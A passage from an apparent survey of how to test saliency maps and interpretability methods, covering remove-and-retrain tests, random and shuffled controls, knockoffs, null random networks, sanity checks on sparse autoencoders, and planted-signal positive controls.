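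The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the original network computes f = x₁. A correct map gives x₂ no importance. But if the tester removes x₁ and retrains, the new network learns to use x₂, its accuracy stays the same, and the correct map appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs. They argue that accuracy would drop suddenly once every copy of the information is gone, which would reveal the redundancy. However, a correct map ranks x₂ with the irrelevant inputs, so the drop might come only after the tester has removed most of them.

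Their demonstration on artificial data shows how the two kinds of test can disagree. They generated 16 features, of which only the first four contained the signal, and added noise that was shared across the features. They fitted a linear model and removed features following what they call the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 features without signal first. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, but when they did, it stayed the same until they began removing the informative features. They take this as a success for ROAR and a failure for testing without retraining.

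But the original model used the 12 features. They share noise with the informative ones, so they act as suppressors, like b in f = a − b. The drop in accuracy when they are removed without retraining correctly reflects that model's reliance on them. ROAR correctly shows that a new model can be accurate without them, so it is better suited to finding which pixels contain information about the label than to checking a saliency map of a particular network.

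### Filling holes from their surroundings

Retraining also lets a network learn from the holes that removal leaves. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and a saliency map always marks the object correctly, removing the marked region leaves a grey hole on the same side. A new network can then predict the side from the hole, so accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly even though it is correct.

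Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained only on the masks, which show where a method would remove pixels, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images.

An alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed regions hard to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours all have the value 6 and the diagonal ones 3, the new value is 4 × 6/6 + 4 × 3/12 = 5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the averaging equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so a network cannot recognise the exact averages.

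Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. ROAD's way of replacing pixels raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so they dropped the retraining. Testing one method then took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

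ROAD does not retrain the network, so it also answers the objection that ROAR tests a different model. But better agreement between tests does not prove that they are accurate, and Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. ROAD also removes less than its name suggests, because filling a hole from its surroundings removes fine detail but keeps the general colour. A network that recognises a lawn by its green may therefore hardly respond when ROAD removes part of the lawn.

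### Why the shape of the control matters

A random map usually consists of scattered pixels, while Grad-CAM highlights a smooth blob, so the comparison is unequal. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image from a dataset of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and only 28% when they removed a single random rectangle, although neither method used any information about a model. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can largely reconstruct a missing pixel from those around it, but it cannot do this when a whole part of the bird, such as the head, is missing.

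A method can therefore beat scattered random pixels under ROAR just by producing compact blobs. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring the maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring improved the ROAR score, meaning it lowered the retrained network's accuracy, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and it improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps brought it level with Grad-CAM.

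Song and colleagues point out that blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map. But blurring can make information already in the map easier to use. If a gradient map is noisy from pixel to pixel but correct on average over a region, a blurred version ranks regions better, so some of the improvement from blurring may be real.

They also prove that a map with no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one with complete information. For example, suppose the label is a copy of the first of two coin flips. An informative method marks whichever flip the model uses, which is the first for some models and the second for others. A new network trained without the first flip has 50% accuracy, while one trained without the second has 100%. A method that always marks the first flip always brings accuracy down to 50%, so it gets a better score, even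 though its map is the same for every model.

A fair random control should have the same shape as the region under test. Jaheen's control regions in mammograms meet this standard. For maps that highlight scattered areas, a tester could shift or rotate the whole map, which preserves its shape but means it no longer lines up with the image.

### Tests that disagree with one another

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined how reliable removal tests are. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a network with 86% accuracy. They removed pixels one at a time, replacing each with either the average colour or a random one.

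When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best if the pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they were replaced with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, the order reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, did best, and gradient times input did worst.

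A test on which an edge detector does best cannot be measuring only what the network relies on. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing these areas with the average colour does little harm. The edge detector does badly in the opposite order, when the highest-scoring pixels are replaced first, partly because setting every pixel along an edge to the same colour changes the edge's contrast but does not remove it.

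Gradient times input has a different problem. Its lowest scores are negative, so the test first removes pixels that count against the class, which should raise the output. But 59% of the images already had a probability above 0.99, which could hardly rise further. On images with a probability of 0.8 or less, the methods with negative scores did better than random. Testing the raw class score instead of the probability might avoid this problem.

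The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48, well below the usual standard of 0.65, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. Some of this variation could be real, since a method may work better on some images than on others. Even so, a good average score is weak evidence that the next map can be trusted. These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different tests and reporting where they disagree.

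### Arguing for the wrong label

Gupta and colleagues criticise removal tests for checking only whether the highlighted pixels support the network's answer. A method might be able to find pixels that support a wrong answer just as well. In one case, a network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 for a photograph and "frog" a probability of no more than 0.00001. The researchers chose which pixels to keep and turned the rest grey. The average "frog" probability along the insertion curve for this mask was 0.71, because the pattern of grey pixels had itself become evidence for a frog.

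They therefore make a map for each label and compare the area under its insertion curve with the probability the network gives that label on the intact image. The two values should be close. The table shows their results for one photograph, using their own method with strong and weak smoothing.

| | "Desk" | "Desktop computer" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the intact image | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Area under the curve, strong smoothing | 0.65 | 0.15 |
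| Area under the curve, weak smoothing | 0.70 | 0.29 |

An ordinary insertion test scores only the map for "desk", and weak smoothing does better on it. But with weak smoothing, the map for "desktop computer" makes the network more than twice as confident in that label as the whole photograph does. Gupta and colleagues call a method sound if it does not overstate the evidence for a label in this way. The soundness score is the intact probability divided by the area, capped at 1, which gives about 0.45 for weak smoothing and 0.87 for strong smoothing. A second score, which they call completeness, penalises a method that understates the evidence for a label. It does not measure whether attribution scores sum to the change in output.

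Their method searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the label probable when pixels from a randomly chosen training image replace all the others. The second image adds competing evidence, so the chosen pixels must support the label more strongly than they would against plain grey. Using grey in the search instead lowered the method's average score for not understating labels from 0.84 to 0.64, and its soundness from 0.84 to 0.76. But the tests themselves still used grey, so the distribution problem could affect them.

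A high soundness score means little on its own. A random map scored 0.69, better than the 0.58 for one version of Gupta and colleagues' method, because a random map provides weak evidence for every label. The researchers also found that returning the same map for all labels raises the score, although such a map cannot explain why the network preferred one label to another.

### Maps for a detector of AI-generated images

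In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews and asked whether saliency maps could serve as evidence for its classifications. They tested 15 saliency methods, along with random, centre and edge maps, on 200 photographs that an AI tool had partly edited and 60 that AI had generated entirely. For the edited photographs, they knew which area the tool had been asked to change.

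The best method scored 0.466 for overlap with the edited area, practically the same as the centre map's 0.462. The random map scored 0.170. Another common measure is whether the highest point of the map falls inside the edited area. On that measure, the edge map beat every method that returned usable maps for all the photographs. These results alone might suggest that the methods' maps contain no information about the detector.

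The results differed on the deletion test, in which the researchers blurred the highlighted regions step by step, measured the average drop in the detector's raw score, and subtracted the drop for a random map. Twelve of the 15 methods clearly beat the random map on edited photographs, and eight did on generated ones. The centre and edge maps did not beat it on either, and the centre map was worse than random on generated photographs. Occlusion was among the best methods on the deletion test but scored only 0.256 on overlap. The detector may well rely on traces outside the edited area, so poor overlap does not count against a map that passes the deletion test.

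The result depended heavily on the detector. An earlier version had classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no saliency method did better than the random map on that version. Its score stayed low whatever the researchers removed, so the test could not distinguish between the methods. Before blaming a saliency method for a failure, a tester should check that removing part of the image can change the detector's score.

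The result again depended on what replaced the removed regions. For the earlier detector, switching from blur to the average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for the methods that work on whole regions. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this check on the final detector. Their version of occlusion also measures importance by blurring patches, so a deletion test that uses blur may favour it.

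### Random regions in vision-language models

Removal tests also work for models that give text answers to questions about images, since the tester can count how often the answer changes. *AnswerMap* (2026) introduces a method that cuts an image into eight rows and eight columns and shows the model each strip on its own, asking whether the strip contains what the question is about. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column.

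The test takes questions that the model answers correctly, turns the eight highest-scoring of the 64 cells grey, and repeats the questions. The table shows the share of answers that changed for Qwen3-VL-4B on TextVQA, which has questions about text in photographs, and GQA, which has questions about objects and how they relate.

| Cells removed | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap's top eight | 53.4% | 22.4% |
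| Occlusion's top eight | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention's top eight, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Eight random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Eight random cells that no method picked | 3.3% | 2.7% |

On TextVQA, about 45 of the 53 percentage points are specific to the cells AnswerMap chose. Blurring the cells instead of turning them grey gave almost the same figures, so the result does not seem to depend on the odd look of grey squares. On GQA, the cells with the highest attention weights did worse than random ones, which is further evidence against treating attention weights as a measure of importance.

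One random control draws eight of the 64 cells from the whole image, while the other excludes the cells that the methods picked. The first shares one cell, on average, with any given set of eight, so it sometimes removes relevant cells by chance. The second avoids this but selects more blank walls and sky, where removing cells does little harm. The first is therefore the more conservative comparison.

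Neither control matches the shape of the region AnswerMap removes. AnswerMap's scores are products of rows and columns, so its top cells tend to form a block, while random cells are usually scattered. A block is more likely to cover a whole word or object, so some of the gap may come from this difference in shape. Moving the same pattern of cells to another part of the image would show how much.

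## Using control inputs to set a threshold for chance

In a removal test, removing random regions shows how large an effect a saliency method has to exceed. Attribution scores need a similar reference point because networks respond at least slightly to most inputs and approximations add noise. Even an irrelevant column in a table will usually get a score above zero, so a score of 0.02 could reflect a weak effect or none. Control inputs that contain no information about the label show how large a score can get by chance.

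### Shuffled copies and shuffled labels

Boruta, a feature-selection program that Kursa and Rudnicki described in 2010, copies every column in a table and shuffles the values in each copy, so any relationship between a copy and the label is accidental. It then trains a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on the originals and copies together. It records which original columns got a higher importance score than the highest-scoring copy, then reshuffles and repeats.

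Suppose a column beats the best copy in 18 of 20 runs. If each run were a fair coin toss, the probability of at least 18 wins would be

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

because there are 190 ways to lose two runs, 20 ways to lose one and one way to lose none. Testing many columns calls for a stricter limit. Dividing an overall limit of 5% among 100 columns leaves 0.0005 for each, so 18 wins are enough. With 1,000 columns the limit is 0.00005, and a column needs 19.

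The coin-toss calculation is cautious in one way, since a useless column should beat the best of many copies less than half the time. But the runs all use the same data, so they are not independent, and repeating the shuffle can't replace new data. Suppose that every column is useless and that a column's importance depends only on its values and the labels. The best original column then has the same score in all 20 runs, and that score is equally likely to have any rank among the 21 scores made up of itself and the best copy's score from each run. It therefore has a 3/21, or 14%, chance of being in the top three, which means winning at least 18 runs. The coin-toss probability of 0.0002 per column would suggest a chance of at most 2% that any of 100 columns wins that often. Randomness in the forest would probably reduce the 14%.

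Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, shuffled the labels instead and retrained the forest each time. This gives every column its own distribution of chance scores, which matters because some importance measures favour columns with many different values. Suppose a randomly assigned patient number gets an importance of 0.08 and the patient's sex gets 0.03. With shuffled labels, the patient number reaches 0.08 in 60 of 99 runs, while sex never reaches 0.03. A standard estimate of the p-value, the probability of a score at least this high by chance, is

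p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffled runs).

This gives p-values of 0.61 for the patient number and 0.01 for sex, so sex, the column with the lower score, is the informative one. The added 1s count the real result as one of the possible arrangements, which prevents a p-value of zero.

### Knockoffs

Shuffling a column also destroys its relationship with the other columns. If only a affects the label but b is correlated with a, then b will score higher than its shuffled copies even though it adds no information about the label once a is known. Barber and Candès designed a better copy, the knockoff, in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). A knockoff is an artificial column, built without using the labels, that has the same relationships with the other columns as the original.

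For each feature, let W be its importance minus the importance of its knockoff. If the feature adds nothing, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of useless features with W ≤ −t therefore indicates how many useless features have W ≥ t. Nobody knows which features are useless, but counting every feature with W ≤ −t can only overestimate the number, as *Panning for Gold* (2016) explains in extending the method to a wider range of models. If a researcher selects all features with W ≥ t, the estimated false discovery rate, or share of the selection that is useless, is

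(1 + number of W ≤ −t) / (number of W ≥ t).

The researcher chooses the lowest t that keeps this estimate within a set limit. Here is an invented example.

| Threshold t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 3/16 ≈ 0.19 |
| 1 | 24 | 7 | 8/24 ≈ 0.33 |

With a limit of 20%, the researcher sets t at 2 and selects 16 features, of which about three may be useless. Some versions, including one in *Multiple testing* (2026), leave out the 1. But three useless features will all have a positive W one time in eight, and without the 1 the estimate for that selection would be zero. Barber and Candès found that the 1 is needed to control the rate when there are very few discoveries. Adding the 1 also means that a researcher with a 10% limit will select at least ten features or none.

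The guarantee covers the average over many datasets, not the particular 16 features. It also depends on good knockoffs, which require a good model of how the features vary together. Building such a model is feasible for many tables but much harder for the pixels of a photograph.

### Predicting the label and affecting the output

Boruta, shuffled labels and ordinary knockoffs all test whether a feature helps predict the label, not whether a particular trained network uses it. In the earlier example of f = 3a + 0b, where b is always 2.5 times a, b scores much higher than its shuffled copies, although the model doesn't use it. Knockoffs avoid selecting b, but they don't select a either. A copy of either feature that keeps the exact relationship with the other must be identical to the original, so W is zero for both.

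A tester who wants to know what a network uses has to keep the network fixed and change its inputs. It is not enough to replace the label with the network's output in a standard test, which checks whether the output is independent of a feature once the other features are known. Burns and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) that the output is never independent in this sense if any change to the feature alters the output numerically. With enough data, the test would identify nearly every pixel as important.

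A tester can check whether the network's output is surprising compared with what it would produce if the feature came from an uninformative distribution. To test a dog's face, for example, the tester could fill the face region in 99 ways that fit the rest of the photograph and run the network on each version. If exactly one version gets a "dog" score at least as high as the original's, the p-value is (1 + 1)/(1 + 99) = 0.02. The test needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret.

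The result depends on what fills the region. If the fills are mostly grass, the real face will look important. If they are mostly other dogs' faces, the score will hardly change and the real face will look unimportant, even if the network needs a face to recognise a dog. Burns and colleagues let the choice of fills depend on the application, so a tester should report the fills along with the p-value.

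### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. A saliency map of 224 by 224 pixels can have the same problem. Testing each of its 50,176 pixels at the 5% level would mark about 2,500 as important even if none were.

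*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks have produced their own dead salmons, meaning plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its simplest example, some of the internal activity in a randomly initialized version of the language model BERT correlated with whether 300 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A correction for multiple tests would remove that result, but not results that clearly beat guessing and are still no better than those from a random network.

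The paper therefore proposes running the whole analysis on many random versions of the network and calculating a p-value with the formula above. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The method needs no retraining, since the null networks can have random weights.

Three experiments applied this method to probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random networks. When the probes identified parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks. Probes on Pythia-160m, another language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the raw word representations explained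 about 45% of the variation. Passing these representations through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than that.

These comparisons do not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. A random network preserves much of the information in its input, and a word such as "terrible" already reveals the sentiment of a review. A probe's performance on the random networks is the baseline for an untrained network, and only improvement over it is evidence of something learned. Researchers can also use other null models, such as randomizing a single block of layers to test whether a result depends on what that block learned.

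The choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of null model. For attribution methods, the paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the effects of changing the inputs as the test statistic. Some perfectly accurate methods would fail this test. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient times input equals the effect of setting each input to zero, whatever the weights. The correlation is 1 for the trained model and for every random one, so p = 1. Random networks are a suitable null for testing whether a finding reflects training, but not whether a map is accurate. The parameter randomization test avoids this problem by comparing the maps themselves.

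The paper argues more broadly that an explanation is an estimate and should come with a measure of uncertainty, for example from repeating the analysis with other data or random seeds. But more data may not help if several explanations fit equally well. In its example, a network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Keeping only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly. An analysis that always reported A would look completely stable, although B is just as good an explanation. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and narrowing them down with further interventions, such as setting A and B separately.

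This advice is sound for claims about how a network works, but it would be excessive for early exploration, which the paper exempts. The p-value is also the easier part to adopt, because a researcher can add 20 random networks to an existing analysis, whereas finding every explanation that fits may be impossible for a large network.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Much of the debate about dead salmons concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that splits another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct the original activity. To interpret a feature, researchers usually show a language model text that activates it, ask for a description, and score the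 description by how well it predicts where else the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on what the network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They also included a stricter control, a trained model that received new random noise in place of a word's representation each time the word appeared. For each SAE, a language model described and scored 100 features.

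On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, so the scores did partly distinguish trained from random versions of those models. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers.

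That difference supports the main reply to the study. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update ...*, argued that "active on this word" is the easiest kind of description to get right, so random networks can score well with trivial features. One noted that all three sample features from random networks in the paper's appendix responded to a single word. Another recalled that Anthropic had tried SAEs on a small random network in 2023 and could not make sense of the features that responded to more than one word. Heap and colleagues largely agree, and say their results show a limit of the scores, not that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

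Other measurements separate trained from random networks much better. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks trained on records of chess games and scored how well the features could reconstruct the board. The best score was 0.85 for a trained network and 0.01 for a random one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs on a random GPT-2 also earned high description scores, but their features did not recur when the researchers retrained the SAEs from a different random start.

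### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In one version, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the encoder was random and fixed, except for its activation thresholds. In the third, training could move each decoder direction only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

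The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best one or five features, and guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection, one feature | Concept detection, five features | Causal editing |
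|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Feature descriptions scored 0.88 with nearly fixed directions and 0.90 with full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs and that the usual measures cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. The second conclusion is well supported, because a single feature with a fixed random direction achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. A score of 0.72 alone is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features.

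But "match" is too strong. In the abstract, the random SAEs score 0.69 on concept detection and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72 on both for the fully trained SAE, but the two random scores come from different versions. The version that did best on editing was clearly worse at detecting concepts, and vice versa. Across 30 comparisons covering three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on concept detection and in 20 on causal editing. On some layers, every SAE scored close to 0.5 on causal editing, so that test could hardly have shown a difference.

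The random versions also learned a good deal because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, training still adjusted whichever parts were not fixed. Even the "nearly fixed" directions could move considerably. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to an unrelated direction, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681. The fixed directions in the table were not purely random either, because the researchers drew them to match the overall pattern of variation in real activity.

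In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, so the results don't depend on what counts as random. Three of the four types of SAE recovered 7% to 9% of the features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. This is more direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activity well without finding the right features, though real features are probably not independent of one another as these were.

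### A random control that was not null

Random numbers can also become informative as an analysis processes them. In *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, Smytzek and Zeller (2026) studied programs that rank lines of code by how likely they are to contain a bug. For each of 310 Python bugs, they trained a random forest to distinguish failing test runs from passing ones, using features such as whether a variable was empty at a certain line. They assigned each feature's importance to the lines it came from and used the resulting weights to adjust five standard rankings.

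Their preregistered negative control replaced the learned importances with uniform random numbers. But each line's weight was the highest importance of any feature assigned to it, and the highest of several random numbers tends to increase with how many there are. For k random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest is k/(k + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for one feature and 0.9 for nine. The random weights therefore mostly reflected how many features each line had. The median rank correlation between weight and feature count was 0.97, compared with 0.38 for the learned weights.

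Smytzek and Zeller added a better control that shuffled the learned importances among the features. It kept the importance values and the number of features per line the same, and removed only the connection between each feature and its importance. The table shows how often a faulty line came first, averaged over the five rankings.

| Weights | Faulty line ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 15.3% |
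| Learned importances | 16.1% |
| Uniform random numbers | 17.3% |
| Shuffled learned importances | 14.3% |
| Highest weight given to the faulty lines | 49.4% |

The last row shows that correct weights could have helped a lot. The differences among the other rows are negligible by the study's standard, so the faulty control did not change the conclusion that the learned importances hardly helped. But it could have misled a reader into taking the 17.3% as evidence that adding pure noise improves the ranking. That result may instead reflect that lines with many features are more likely to contain bugs.

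The same mistake is easy to make with saliency maps. If a tester divides an image into segments and scores each one by its brightest pixel in the map, a random map will favour the largest segments, which often contain the main object. Before using a random control, the tester should check whether its final scores correlate with size, position or anything else the randomization was supposed to make irrelevant.

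## Testing with inputs the model is known to use

A saliency method can score every unimportant input below the chance threshold and still miss an input that determines the output. For someone checking a medical classifier, this is often more dangerous than highlighting an unimportant input. If the classifier bases its diagnosis on the hospital's name printed on an X-ray and the map doesn't highlight the name, the checker may well approve the classifier. Positive controls test for this mistake by using inputs the model is known to use.

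### Planting a dependence

Researchers usually create the dependence themselves, in four steps:

1. They plant a signal, such as a watermark or a made-up word, in the training examples so that it determines the label.
2. They confirm that the trained network uses the signal, by adding it to new examples and checking that the output changes.
3. They run the attribution method on examples that contain the signal.
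4. They compare the signal's score with chance, and ideally with its score in a network that does not use it.

Zhang and colleagues' concern that a network may not use designed data as intended matters less here. The network has to use the planted signal, which the second step checks, but it can also use other things, as long as the tester doesn't expect the signal to get all the importance.

The last step matters because planted signals tend to stand out. Suppose a tag covers 2% of an X-ray and receives 30% of the importance, which is 15 times its share of the area. If the tag also receives 25% in a network that doesn't use it, only 5 of the 30 percentage points reflect the first network's use of the tag.

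### Debugging tests

In an early study of this kind, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, and trained a network to tell the animals apart. The network was 97% accurate when shown only the backgrounds. They compared the maps from 15 methods with a mask that marked only the background as important. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.08 for the other two, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad.

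With a second, more lenient mask, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad rose from 0.075 to the highest score. This mask weighted the background by each method's own saliency map of the background without an animal. A method could therefore score well just by treating the background the same with and without the animal, as an edge detector would.

Since the network could also recognise the animals alone, the 97% does not show how much it relied on the background when both were present. Zhou and colleagues add that cutting out the animal still leaves its outline in the background. Placing dogs against skies and birds in bamboo forests would have been a better check, because the animal and the background would then point to different labels.

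The same study tested whether maps reveal wrong labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and one with the wrong label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, so they concluded that the methods might not help to find labelling errors. But the network trained on the flawed labels was only 93.2% accurate on its training images. It may have failed to learn many of the wrong labels, in which case similar maps would be correct.

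They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The table shows the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
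| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant model did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected the other faulty models mainly because the predictions were wrong. Most people can see when a network has misidentified a dog, so this may not carry over to tasks where users cannot judge the predictions.

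### A signal that the user does not suspect

The researchers in these tests already knew which feature to look for in the maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps would alert someone who didn't know. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

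Their intervention check was stricter than the earlier study's. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network assigned to another class, then counted how many switched to the signal's class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

For images with the tag, they compared each map with a mask marking only the tag. The table gives the average SSIM.

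| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation scored highest for networks that use the tag, but much of each method's score also appears for the normal networks. On dogs, the gradient's map resembled the tag more closely when the network did not rely on it. Some of these false alarms may reflect real but small effects, since a tag can change the network's raw score for a class without changing the predicted class. Even so, a user who saw the tag highlighted on a dog photograph would have learned very little about which network produced the map. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

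The researchers compared maps from the two kinds of network on images without the tag, to imitate a user who doesn't know about it. The SSIM was 0.32 to 0.42 for three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. The lower figures suggest the maps differed, but two normal networks trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and the comparison needed such a pair as a control.

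Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied with a design that allows for differences between training runs. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which group the network belonged to. They tested it on explanations from 60 networks it had not been trained on, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With heatmaps of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise. For images of the affected class, its accuracy was still 84% to 90% when the signal was absent.

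The earlier measure also did a poor job of separating noise from perfect heatmaps. It gave heatmaps of pure noise 0.965 for similarity to the correct mask, and perfect heatmaps 1. The new classifier scored 51% on the noise and 82% on the perfect heatmaps, but it had learned from thousands of labelled explanations involving the same signal. The experiment therefore shows that the maps contain information about the signal, but it doesn't show that anyone could find that information without knowing what to look for.

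Adebayo and colleagues' second user study had 200 participants. One group saw only the predictions. Other groups saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, a method that tests how sensitive a network is to a concept defined by example images. Half of each group was warned about possible spurious signals. The table again shows median ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

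| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious model. The maps seem to have had some effect, as the median rating for the spurious model was one point lower with SmoothGrad than with predictions alone. But a rating of 3 means the tester is undecided, and an undecided tester may still approve the model.

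### Planted words

Text makes it easier to check whether a method has found the right input, because a planted word has a definite position. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted made-up words into film reviews and online comments. Under the simplest rule, one inserted word determined the label. Under the second, that word determined the label only if another inserted word was also present. Under the third, the order of two inserted words determined the label. For the two-word rules, they also inserted one of the words alone into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither word was enough by itself.

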